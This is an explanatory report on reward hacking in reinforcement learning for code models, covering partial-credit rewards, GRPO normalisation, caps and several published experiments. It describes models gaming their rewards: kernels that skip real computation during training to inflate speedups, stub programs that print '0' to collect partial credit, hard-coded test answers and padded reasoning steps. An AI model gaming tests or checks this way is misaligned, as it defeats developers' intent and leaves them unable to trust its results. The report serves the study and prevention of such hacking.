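# Reward hacking of partial-credit signals in reinforcement learning for code

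## How code models are rewarded, and why partial credit is used

Reinforcement learning for code trains a language model to write programs by running the programs it writes and rewarding it based on the results. In the simplest version, only a program that passes every test earns a reward. Many developers add partial-credit signals, which give some reward to a program that isn't fully correct or extra reward to one that is. These signals may reward compiling, passing some of the tests, exercising more of the code, or running faster. They can speed up learning, but they can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that defeats its designers' purpose. A common precaution is to make the extra reward a bounded term, which cannot exceed a fixed maximum, in the hope that it will never outweigh correctness.

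### The training loop

One small example task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The developers have ten hidden tests. Six use lists of odd length, where the median is the middle value. Three use lists of even length, where it is the average of the two middle values, and one uses an empty list, for which the function should return nothing. The developers' reference program sorts the whole list, picks out the middle, and takes 2.0 seconds on a very long list.

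In each round of training, the model receives the task description and samples several answers, called rollouts. A sandbox (an isolated environment where faulty code can't do damage) runs each program on the hidden tests, and a scoring script converts the results into a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make programs like the high-scoring ones more likely and programs like the low-scoring ones less likely. The next round starts from the updated model.

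In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 programs per problem and ran 10,000 updates, making roughly 30 passes over about 1,000 competitive-programming problems. The model therefore wrote about 480 programs for each problem, which gave it many chances to hit on even a rare loophole in the scoring. Once a program that exploits a loophole earns a reward, training reinforces it.

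In some newer set-ups, the model revises its answer over several steps. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) describes an agent that writes a kernel, tests it, reads a profiling report and revises it inside the sandbox. The agent's score tracks progress from valid syntax to speed. A kernel is a small program that runs one computation on a graphics processor (GPU) or, in this case, on Huawei's Ascend chip. Test-based rewards are older than these set-ups. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, trace them back to systems such as CodeRL (2022), which gave different penalties for different kinds of failure and trained a second model to help judge programs.

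### From scores to updates

A common training algorithm for this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others for the same task. For a group of rollouts with rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

where r̄ is the group's mean reward, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely; the size sets the strength of the push. A variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") leaves out the division:

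Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as the step that changes the training objective. GRPO also clips the size of individual updates, which is different from capping a reward.

Suppose one of eight rollouts for the median function is correct, so the mean reward is 0.125. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the correct program gets an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one gets −0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.33, changes these to 2.65 and −0.38. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same calculation and finds that dropping the division shrinks the advantage nearly threefold for a group of eight, and up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128.

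Whether to divide by the standard deviation matters more once rewards are graded. Suppose all eight programs are correct and equally fast, but timing noise gives one a reward of 1.02 while the rest get 1.00. Dividing by the standard deviation gives that program an advantage of 2.65, as large as that of a lone correct program among seven failures. Chambon and colleagues left out the division partly to keep a single timing fluctuation from giving a problem extra weight. The division also rescales bounded reward terms, because it comes after the bound is applied.

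### Why all-or-nothing rewards stall

If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero, with or without the division, and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens constantly on hard tasks. *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds 6% of the time. The chance that all eight rollouts fail is 0.94⁸, or about 61%, so well over half the compute used for sampling and testing contributes nothing to updating the weights.

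The calculation assumes that every task is equally hard, but real task sets usually produce more groups with only failures. If the model instead averaged 6% by solving a tenth of the tasks 60% of the time and never solving the rest, about 90% of groups would contain only failures. Sampling 16 rollouts per group lowers that share to 37% when tasks are equally hard, but has almost no effect here because the model never solves most of the tasks.

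In one run with a model of 7 billion parameters, Chambon and colleagues gave a single pass or fail for code that had to be both correct and fast. At the start of training, around 40 to 50% of groups provided no learning signal, and in most of those groups every program had failed. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLPF* that rewarding speed does not help here either, because running time is only meaningful once a program works. Partial credit can help. If a program that compiles earns slightly more than one that does not, a group of eight failures can still contain a difference to learn from.

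### Three kinds of partial credit

Giving failing programs partial credit directly addresses the stall. A median function that mishandles lists of even length passes seven of the ten tests, so a developer might give it a reward of 0.7. Another approach bases the reward on how far the program gets. Jing and colleagues assigned four values to failures: −0.05 if the answer contains no usable program, 0 if the program does not compile, 0.05 if it compiles but crashes, and 0.10 if it runs but gives a wrong output. A correct program receives at least 0.15, so it always scores higher than a failing one. However, partial credit can also reward a program that makes no attempt at the problem. A function whose only line returns nothing compiles, runs, and passes the empty-list test, but it includes no method for finding a median.

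When a model is trained to write tests, its reward is usually based on line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. The median function has separate lines for odd-length, even-length and empty lists, so a suite that tries only odd-length lists leaves some of those lines unexecuted. Masud and colleagues also list branch coverage, which counts the alternative paths through a program, and mutation coverage, which measures whether the tests detect deliberately planted bugs. Line coverage alone does not require tests to check the function's results, so a test that calls the function once with each kind of list achieves full coverage even if it ignores what the function returns.

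GPU work uses a different measure, runtime coverage, which is the share of total GPU running time spent in kernels the model wrote. If a model finds a median by sorting with a standard library and writes its own kernel only to pick out the middle value, its runtime coverage is close to zero, because sorting takes nearly all the time. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one case in which the model's kernel accounted for 0.014% of GPU time and another in which the model's kernels accounted for 86.15%.

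Speed rewards usually start from the speedup, which is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the model's program. If the reference takes 2.0 seconds to compute a median and the model's program takes 0.5, the speedup is 4. Raw speedups are hard to compare between tasks, because some programs can be made a hundred times faster and others hardly any faster. Jing and colleagues therefore measured how much the model had closed the gap in running time between a plain baseline and an expert's program. With a baseline of 2.0 seconds and an expert time of 0.5, a program that takes 1.0 second closes two thirds of the gap and scores 0.67. Scores are limited to the range 0 to 1, and a program that fails the tests scores 0.

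### Hacking, laziness, noise and trade-offs

Reward hacking is one reason a model can score well under such rewards and still produce disappointing code. Other common reasons are lazy optimisation, measurement noise, and a genuine trade-off of correctness for speed. These need different remedies, and bounding the reward is more relevant to some than to others.

In reward hacking proper, a program only appears to do the job. *AutoTriton* (2025) describes training a model to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU code. The model learned to pass the tests without writing valid Triton. The developers then made part of the reward depend on a marker that every Triton kernel must carry, and the number of invalid answers fell from 18 to 5 on one benchmark and from 25 to 6 on another. A model can still get around this check by writing a kernel with the right marker and never calling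 it. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu and colleagues show a program that did this and also skipped the real computation whenever it ran in the default training mode, which inflated its measured speedup. To prevent this, they count an answer as incorrect if no Triton kernel executes. Lowering the maximum speed reward would have reduced the benefit of the trick but not eliminated it.

In lazy optimisation, the program is correct and its kernel runs, but the kernel handles a trivial part of the task and leaves the slow parts untouched, like the kernel that only picks out the middle value. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern in their training curves. The share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the reference rose steadily, while the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. Whether to call this hacking is partly a matter of taste, since the model did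 what it was rewarded for. No check for cheating will catch it, so developers have to change the reward.

Timing measurements are noisy even when the model isn't hacking the reward. Chambon and colleagues repeatedly timed unchanged programs on machines that were also running the training, and ranked each program against the same set of human solutions. The rank moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. Repeated measurements moved scores by only about 3 points on a separate cluster that isolates each run, with a ranking method chosen for stability. Many reward caps exist to limit the effect of timing noise rather than to prevent hacking. For example, *Dr. Kernel* caps speedups at 3 so that rare timing errors cannot produce enormous rewards.

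A model rewarded for speed may write faster but less correct programs without exploiting the tests, and this is the behaviour most easily mistaken for reward hacking. For example, it might estimate the median from a sample of the list, which is very fast but sometimes slightly wrong. Speed is rewarded, so the model moves towards riskier programs like this one. Chambon and colleagues measured a shift of this sort when they rewarded correct programs in proportion to their speed. Compared with a correctness-only reward on the same tests, the share of answers that were both correct and fast enough to rank in the faster half of human solutions rose from 20.6% to 21.7%, while the share that were correct at any speed fell from 46.9% to 43.1%. Wrong programs received no reward for speed, so rewarding fast wrong answers cannot explain the loss.

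### Ways to limit a term

Developers can limit the influence of an extra reward in several ways. Suppose a median function runs in 0.2 seconds and the reference takes 2.0 seconds, a speedup of 10.

- A cap cuts off everything above a chosen limit, so that with a cap of 3 the speedup of 10 counts as 3.
- A logarithm pays by the doubling, which turns 10 into about 3.3 but sets no maximum of its own.
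- Buckets replace the exact figure with a few steps, say 0.5 for beating the reference and 1 for being twice as fast.
- A ratio, such as runtime coverage, stays between 0 and 1 by construction.
- A correctness gate pays the extra reward only if the program passes every correctness check.
- A collapsed reward is a single pass or fail, and the program must be both correct and fast enough to pass.

The cap, the logarithm, the buckets and the ratio limit how much reward a program can get, while a correctness gate limits which programs can get it. Developers often combine the two. For example, *Dr. Kernel* caps the speedup and rewards it only in correct kernels. The alternative to a gate is an additive blend, which sums correctness and the other term, so a wrong program can still be rewarded for the other term. Masud and colleagues advise against weighted sums that let such a score make up for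 failed tests. A collapsed reward prevents this entirely, but it brings back the problem that partial credit was supposed to solve, because fewer programs meet the stricter standard and more groups end with eight identical failures.

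## What theory and calculation say a bound can do

Speed caps guard against timing errors, which do the most damage when the timer records far too short a time for the model's program. This can easily happen on a GPU, because the CPU hands over the work without waiting for it to finish, and a timer that stops too soon measures only the handover.

Suppose the reference program and the model's program both take 2.0 seconds, but in one run out of a thousand the timer records 0.02 seconds for the model's program. The true speedup is 1, and the faulty run scores 100. The fault raises the average speedup by about 0.1, but it gives the measurements a standard deviation of about 3.1, enough to hide the difference between a program that is 1.2 times as fast as the reference and one that is 1.5 times as fast. Capping the speedup at 3, as *Dr. Kernel* does, reduces the rise in the average to 0.002 and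 the standard deviation to about 0.06.

A program that skips the real computation can also score 100, and it will do so every time it runs. The model is therefore rewarded whenever it writes such a program, and it writes them more often after each update. Random faults, by contrast, affect good and bad programs alike, so they partly cancel out over thousands of updates.

### One group of eight kernels

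An example with invented timings, calculated for this report, shows how one false speedup can affect a single GRPO update. Eight kernels pass the tests, with measured speedups of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 100, the last of which is false. The mean is 13.5, so without division by the standard deviation, the best real kernel, at 1.5, gets an advantage of −12.0, and the worst, at 0.9, gets −12.6. Training therefore pushes the model away from the best real kernel almost as hard as from the worst.

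With a cap of 3, the false 100 counts as 3 and the mean falls to 1.375. The real 1.5 now gets +0.125, which has the right sign, but the false kernel gets +1.625, thirteen times as much.

If a check catches the false kernel and gives it a total reward of zero, while each of the others earns 1 for correctness plus its speedup, the mean reward is 1.875. The real kernel with a 1.5x speedup then scores 0.625 above the mean, and the false kernel scores 1.875 below it. Even the slowest real kernel is slightly above the mean.

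| Treatment | Slowest real kernel (0.9) | Fastest real kernel (1.5) | False kernel (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | −12.6 | −12.0 | +86.5 |
| Cap of 3 | −0.475 | +0.125 | +1.625 |
| Check gives the false kernel zero | +0.025 | +0.625 | −1.875 |
| No cap, divided by standard deviation | −0.39 | −0.37 | +2.65 |
| Cap of 3, divided by standard deviation | −0.74 | +0.20 | +2.54 |
| Check, divided by standard deviation | +0.03 | +0.85 | −2.56 |

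A lower cap would not have solved the problem. At a cap of 1.5, the false kernel ties with the best real one. Below 1.5, they still tie, and the cap also starts to erase differences between real kernels. Logarithms, buckets and any other rule that never gives a lower reward for a higher measured speedup can at most remove the false kernel's lead. Ranking it below a real kernel requires other information, such as the result of a check.

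Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the cap further. In a group of eight, no rollout can have an advantage above √7, or about 2.65. The false kernel already reaches that limit without a cap, and the cap only lowers its advantage to 2.54. The cap does help distinguish the seven honest kernels from one another. Without it, their advantages all fall between −0.39 and −0.37, so the update contains almost no information about which of them is better. The cap spreads them out from −0.74 to +0.20. It can therefore be worth having under standard GRPO even though it barely reduces the advantage from cheating.

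### When the size of the reward cancels out

Developers often make a partial-credit term small instead of capping it, on the reasoning that a tenth of a point for compiling cannot compete with a full point for a correct program. Division by the standard deviation can defeat this too, and the algebra is short. Suppose a fraction p of a group earns a reward of b and the rest earn 0. The mean is pb and the standard deviation is b√(p(1 − p)). The advantage of a rollout that earns the reward is then

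A = (b − pb) / (b√(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p)/p)

and b has disappeared. (The tiny constant ε in the GRPO formula only matters if b is close to it in size.) If one program out of eight compiles and none is correct, the one that compiles gets an advantage of 2.65 whether compiling is worth 1 point, 0.1 or 0.001. A lone correct program among seven worthless ones would get the same. Adding a fixed amount to every reward in the group makes no difference either, so the same holds for timing noise among correct programs.

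The size of the term does matter when correctness also varies within the group. Suppose one program is correct and earns 1, one only compiles and earns 0.1, and six earn nothing. The correct program gets an advantage of +2.63, the one that only compiles gets −0.11, and the rest get −0.42. The program that only compiles is now slightly discouraged, as the reward's designers presumably intended, whereas it is strongly encouraged when no other rollout succeeds.

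In all-failure groups, which are common on hard tasks, partial credit of any size therefore produces a full-strength update. Without the division, the advantage is b(1 − p), so reducing the term to a tenth of its size reduces its effect to a tenth. A developer who wants a small term to have a small effect has to leave out the division or control the update in some other way.

### Errors with heavy tails

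Over a whole training run, the danger from rare errors depends on how quickly their probability falls as their size increases. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the answers. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. Training maximises the average of U minus a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from that of the original model. The penalty is meant to keep the model away from behaviour for which the reward is wrong.

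An error X has a heavy tail if Pr(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with such errors, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the original model stays arbitrarily close to zero. They choose a very large threshold t and raise the probability of results worth more than t to c/t, for a constant c. This raises the average reward by at least about c, because each of these results is worth more than t. The KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases, because so little of the model's behaviour has changed.

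In an example also calculated for this report, the probability of an error above x is 1/x², so errors above 100 occur 0.01% of the time. Raising that to 1% adds about 2 to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of less than 0.04 nats. The model could instead raise the frequency of errors above 10,000 from one in a hundred million to one in ten thousand. That also adds about 2, but requires less than 0.001 nats. Exploiting larger errors therefore takes less KL divergence for the same gain in average reward. The true value of the model's answers need not improve in either case.

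Kwa and colleagues found the opposite for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value. In that case, loosening the penalty lets true value grow without limit, provided it has no upper bound. They list a bounded reward as one way to prevent the catastrophic case. This is the strongest theoretical support for a cap, and it applies well to speedups, where a single faulty timing can be dozens of times the true value.

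The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but whether training finds them depends on how training proceeds. If a developer applies a bounded function to the average reward instead of to each individual reward, the problem returns, because rare, enormous errors can still raise the average before the function is applied. Capping every measured speedup avoids this.

A cap removes the benefit of making a cheat more extreme, but the model can still gain by cheating more often. Suppose an exploit adds 2 points to the reward after the cap, and the original model uses it once in a thousand answers. Using it half the time would raise the average reward by about 1 point, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 2.8 nats. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the KL penalty would subtract only 0.28 points.

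Kwa and colleagues also warn that clipping can misstate the goal. Financial returns have heavy tails, so a trading system with clipped rewards would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses. Similarly, with a cap of 3, making a kernel more than three times as fast earns no further reward, even if a genuine tenfold speedup is possible.

### Extra rewards that cannot change the goal

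Since a small reward can still mislead, a natural question is whether some forms of partial credit are safe at any size. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified one. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and for a code model the trained model itself is the policy. The designer gives each state s of the task a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might represent how close the state is to a solution. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

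F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. Every potential that the learner collects on reaching a state is subtracted again on leaving it. Over T steps the intermediate terms cancel and the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In a well-known case from the 1990s, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles. Ng and colleagues traced such bugs to extra rewards that do not have the potential-based form. Using that form fixes the bug and leaves the set of best policies unchanged. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that individual steps around a loop can still have positive rewards, because the guarantee applies to the total. The theorem also has a converse. If the designer knows nothing further about the task,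 no other form of step-by-step extra reward is certain to preserve the best policies.

For tasks that end, the final state must have a potential of zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that no later step subtracts the last potential, so anything left over would bias the total. This condition removes most of what a code developer wanted from partial credit.

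In the median function example, let the potential be the share of the ten tests passed so far, with γ equal to 1. A model that submits drafts passing three, six and seven tests earns 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. When it stops, the potential drops to zero and the model loses 0.7, which brings its total to zero. A model that submitted a one-line stub and stopped would also total zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes the general point that if only the goal earns a reward and final states have zero potential, every finished attempt that misses the goal has the same return.

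Under GRPO, eight failed rollouts with equal totals all get an advantage of zero, so training stalls, which is the problem partial credit was supposed to fix. Potential-based rewards can still help training methods that assign credit to individual steps, for instance over a long series of edits, but they don't help when only the final program is scored, because there are no intermediate steps to reward.

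The developer could skip the final subtraction and let the program that passes seven tests keep its 0.7. This is ordinary partial credit, and it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* deliberately gives up that guarantee to make learning faster. Developers who reward passing some of the tests are making the same trade, whether or not they realize it.

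### When a proxy is safe to optimise

If a correct program earns 1 and partial credit for an incorrect one is capped at 0.1, the best possible model is still one that is always correct. But training rarely reaches such a model. It moves between imperfect models, so it also matters how the reward ranks different mixtures of successes and failures.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built their definition on such comparisons. Let J₁ be the average true reward of a policy and J₂ its average proxy reward, the one used in training. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

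J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that moving from π′ to π improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean three rooms of equal value. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable in this setting. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would be better off with those two clean. A proxy can safely leave things out only if their combined value is no more than the value of each thing it includes.

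Skalse and colleagues proved that an unhackable proxy reward is almost impossible when policies can act at random, as language models do. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. The only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and trivial ones that give every policy the same score. In the simplest version of the argument, one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. A third policy flips a weighted coin at the start to decide which of the two to follow. Any other policy matches the coin-flipping policy's true reward at one weighting and its proxy reward at one weighting. If these weightings differ, a coin weighted halfway between them gives a policy that ranks above the other policy on one reward and below it on the other, so the proxy is hackable. If they are the same for every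 policy, the two rewards put all policies in the same order. The result also holds among nearly optimal policies and among policies that act almost without randomness. Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the list of policies is finite.

Under this definition, capping a compile reward cannot make it safe, because any positive amount changes the ranking of some policies. A smaller amount misranks fewer of them. For example, suppose one model attempts a difficult algorithm, gets it right 5% of the time, and otherwise produces code that does not compile. A second model always writes a stub that compiles but never solves anything. If a correct solution earns 1 and compiling alone earns 0.1, the first model averages 0.05 and the second averages 0.10. The first model scores higher only if compiling earns less than 0.05, which is its success rate. A bound that works on easy tasks can therefore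 be too high for hard ones, which are the tasks partial credit was meant for.

The same reasoning applies when only correct kernels earn a speed reward. Suppose a correct kernel earns 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3. A safe kernel with a speedup of 1 earns 2. A risky kernel with a speedup of 3 earns 4 when it is correct and nothing otherwise, so it has the higher average reward if it is correct more than half the time. If the speedup is instead weighted by 0.1, the safe kernel earns 1.1 and the risky one earns 1.3 when correct, so the risky kernel must be correct more than about 85% of the time to have the higher average reward. The tighter bound therefore limits how much correctness a model can give up for speed and still increase its average reward. This trade-off is one possible reason Chambon and colleagues saw correctness fall even though wrong programs earned nothing.

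A cap can also misrank policies when the goal is speed. If speedup over the reference is capped at 3, a model whose kernels always run three times as fast as the reference averages 3 with or without the cap. A model whose kernels run at the reference speed half the time and nine times as fast the other half has a true average of 5 but a capped average of 2, so the cap ranks it below the first model. Skalse and colleagues warn of a similar problem with a step function that looks like a harmless simplification of a smooth reward curve.

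The weight these results deserve depends on whether the definition is reasonable. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict". It counts policies that training would probably never reach, and they stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a standard only an equivalent reward can meet is too restrictive. It argues that a better definition should apply only to proxies with some reasonable relation to the true goal, and should specify how bad the outcome must be to count as hacking.

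*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formally states the resulting definition. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the model before training. It is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, a model that starts out solving 5% of tasks and ends up writing only stubs has hacked its reward, but one that trades a little correctness for speed has not, as long as it still does better overall than before training. This definition seems closer to what developers worry about, and it allows a well-chosen bound to succeed.

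### Experiments on learned rewards

The most direct experiments on bounding come from outside code, in settings where a reward model does the scoring. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter chat model using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a method in which a second network, called a critic, predicts future reward. They tracked the reward and the win rate, which is how often a separate language model preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning. Without a bound, the reward kept rising while the win rate collapsed. Capping the reward substantially reduced the problem, and lower caps helped more.

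They then compared functions that level off gradually. Their preferred method subtracts the reward of a reference answer and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 that is steepest at zero. The model learns quickly at first, and further increases in the raw score add less and less to the reward. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat answers, this method reached a win rate of 70.8% after adjustment for answer length, compared with 0.1% for PPO with the raw reward.

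Other bounded rewards did much worse. One was a sigmoid shifted to the right, so that it stayed nearly flat at the start, rose abruptly and then levelled off. Hacking appeared later in training even though this reward never exceeded 1. Rescaling rewards to lie between the lowest and highest seen so far gave a respectable win rate of 67.0% after one pass through the data, but the rate declined during a second pass. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average scored 0.0%. A plausible reason is that the average rose as the model found higher-scoring answers, which raised the upper limit too.

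Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit from the sigmoid with GRPO, which is closer to how developers train code models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% under the raw reward. Under the sigmoid, the reward and the win rate still diverged, though less badly, and the win rate finished near 62%. With Qwen3-4B, the win rate finished slightly higher under the raw reward, at about 84% compared with 81% under the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues suggest that much of the sigmoid's advantage comes from keeping PPO's critic stable, and GRPO has no critic.

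Another reason may be that their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If seven answers have a centred score of 3 and one has a score of 6, the sigmoid turns these into about 0.95 and 1.00, shrinking the gap from 3 to about 0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the top answer an advantage of 2.65, the same as it would have without the sigmoid.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found another way for a bound to fail. They trained models on mathematics problems with two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one from a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning. No step could score more than 1, but the total was unbounded because the model being trained decided how many steps to write. It learned to add short, pointless steps, eventually ones consisting of a single word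 or an emoji. One solution collected a total of about 146, when a correct answer was worth 5.

Researchers have tried two repairs, called Clipping and Delta. Clipping replaces each step's score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a chosen threshold. Steps that score at or above the threshold get zero and the rest get a negative reward, so extra steps can never raise the total. Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next one, and ignores the final step because the answer itself is scored there. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their rewards are 0.1, −0.15 and 0.95. These add up to 0.9, the first step's score, because the later scores cancel out. Adding steps in the middle therefore doesn't change the total. The same kind of cancellation makes potential-based shaping work, although Delta leaves the first step's score in the total.

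| Reward for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark (%) |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.90 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 |
| Plus raw step scores, after one pass | 11.16 |
| Plus normalised step scores, after two passes | 29.66 |
| Plus normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.36 |
| Plus Clipping | 30.30 |
| Plus Delta | 30.68 |
| Plus both | 31.44 |

These figures are for answers in which the model always picks its most likely next word. Bounding the total prevented accuracy from collapsing to less than half its original level. The improvement over rewarding correct answers alone was under one point, and for one of the larger models, Qwen2-Math-7B, the combined method was slightly worse (76.00% against 76.42%). Gao and colleagues also tested two common remedies on artificially padded solutions. Dividing the step scores by the number of steps and subtracting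 a fixed penalty per step could each still give a padded solution a higher total than the original.

In code too, capping each reward does not limit the total if the model controls how many rewards it collects. For example, an agent that earns a small bonus for each successful compilation can compile the same file fifty times. To prevent this, the developer needs to cap the total or reward only improvement.

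### What changes when the reward is a measurement

A bound works differently on a speedup or a test result than on a reward model's score. Fu and colleagues found that their reward model's scores tracked the win rate until the estimated preference for an answer reached about 0.8, and became unreliable above that, so levelling off at the top lost little useful information. A measured speedup of 10, however, may be real, and repeated timing on an otherwise idle machine can often show whether it is. Capping it discards information that a better measurement would have kept.

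Errors in learned rewards and in measured speedups probably also have different tails. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of outputs from two reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best text they found in 1% of its outputs would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13 nats. Timing errors can be extreme, because a stopped clock can make an ordinary kernel appear to be the fastest in its group. The case for capping speedups to protect against noise is therefore stronger than the case for capping the learned rewards on which researchers have tested bounds.

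The case for a bound as protection against cheating is weaker. Hacking a reward model often raises scores gradually, and a bound stops the rise. But a kernel that skips its computation can reach the bound in one jump and stay there. Stubs are a problem at low scores. Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that rises quickly at first, because they found low scores relatively safe to optimise. In code, such a reward gives generous credit for compiling and passing the easiest tests, which a stub can do without attempting the task.

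Measured rewards offer developers a remedy that chat training mostly lacks. They can rerun a kernel with fresh inputs, compare its output with the reference program's, and confirm that the intended code ran. If a check fails, they can set the reward to zero, which put the false kernel last in the worked example. This protects only against exploits the checks can detect.

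## Experiments that pay failing programs partial credit

Stubs are hard to tell apart from other failing programs, because a program that runs and gives a wrong answer may be an honest mistake. Developers who reward failing programs therefore tend to rely on keeping the reward small. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, tried this while training models to write code in languages that are rare in public code, such as Lua and Fortran. They normally gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed every test and 0 to all others. In one experiment, they also gave 0.2 to programs that finished without an error but gave a wrong answer.

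### A reward of 0.2 for running cleanly

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 5,369 problems from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site. The model went through the problems once under GRPO, writing 32 Lua programs for each. They then tested it on 499 contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 105 held-out Codeforces problems, counting only fully correct programs.

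| Training reward | LiveCodeBench, in Lua (% correct) | Held-out Codeforces problems (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 23.00 | 24.76 |
| With the extra 0.2, first run | 18.57 | 13.33 |
| With the extra 0.2, second run | 20.16 | 15.62 |

The difference on LiveCodeBench could be normal variation between runs. Two more pass-or-fail runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.87% and 21.58%, which puts the better partial-credit run within the normal spread. The Codeforces result is much stronger. It has no repeat runs, but a spread of about three points would not explain a drop of nine to eleven.

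The training records show signs of reward hacking. Average reward from the 0.2 term rose faster than average reward from full solutions. The models often described their answer as a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed "0". Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues give no figure for how common these programs were. They also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, and saw models hard-code the answers to those tests. Both partial-credit models still did far better on LiveCodeBench than the untrained model, which scored 11%, so they had also learned some real programming.

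### Why a stub can beat an honest attempt

A short calculation, which is not in *Agnostics*, shows how a term worth a fifth of the full reward can cause this. A program that prints a fixed string runs cleanly and is wrong on almost any problem, so it earns 0.2 every time. An honest attempt passes every test with probability p, runs cleanly but gives a wrong answer with probability q, and otherwise crashes, times out or fails to compile. Its average reward is

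p + 0.2q

If p is 0.05 and q is 0.5, the average is 0.15, and the model does better by printing "0".

For a partial reward of any size b, the honest attempt has the higher average when p + bq > b. Writing c for the chance of a crash, timeout or compile failure, so that q = 1 − p − c, this becomes

p/c > b/(1 − b)

A clean wrong answer earns exactly what the stub earns, so the comparison depends only on how often the model passes relative to how often it crashes. With b at 0.2, honest attempts earn more than the stub on average only if the model passes more than once for every four crashes. In the example it passes once for every nine, so honest attempts would earn more only if b were below 0.1. The previous section's comparison, in which every failed attempt also failed to compile, is the special case where q is zero.

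The condition gets easier to meet as a model improves, as these invented figures show.

| Model | Passes (p) | Clean but wrong (q) | Crashes (c) | Average honest reward when b = 0.2 | b must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| Example above | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Improving | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.375 |
| Strong | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

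A reward of 0.2 favours the stub for the two weaker models and an honest attempt for the two stronger ones. A weak model that learns to write stubs makes fewer honest attempts, so it gets less of the practice that would raise p.

The condition applies to each problem separately. A model can do best by solving the easy problems and printing "0" for the hard ones, which would fit the mixed results in *Agnostics*. Unfamiliar languages probably worsen the problem by raising c. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used a language model to classify bugs in OCaml programs. It found syntax errors in 55% of the programs from the untrained Qwen 3 4B, and in 35% after pass-or-fail training.

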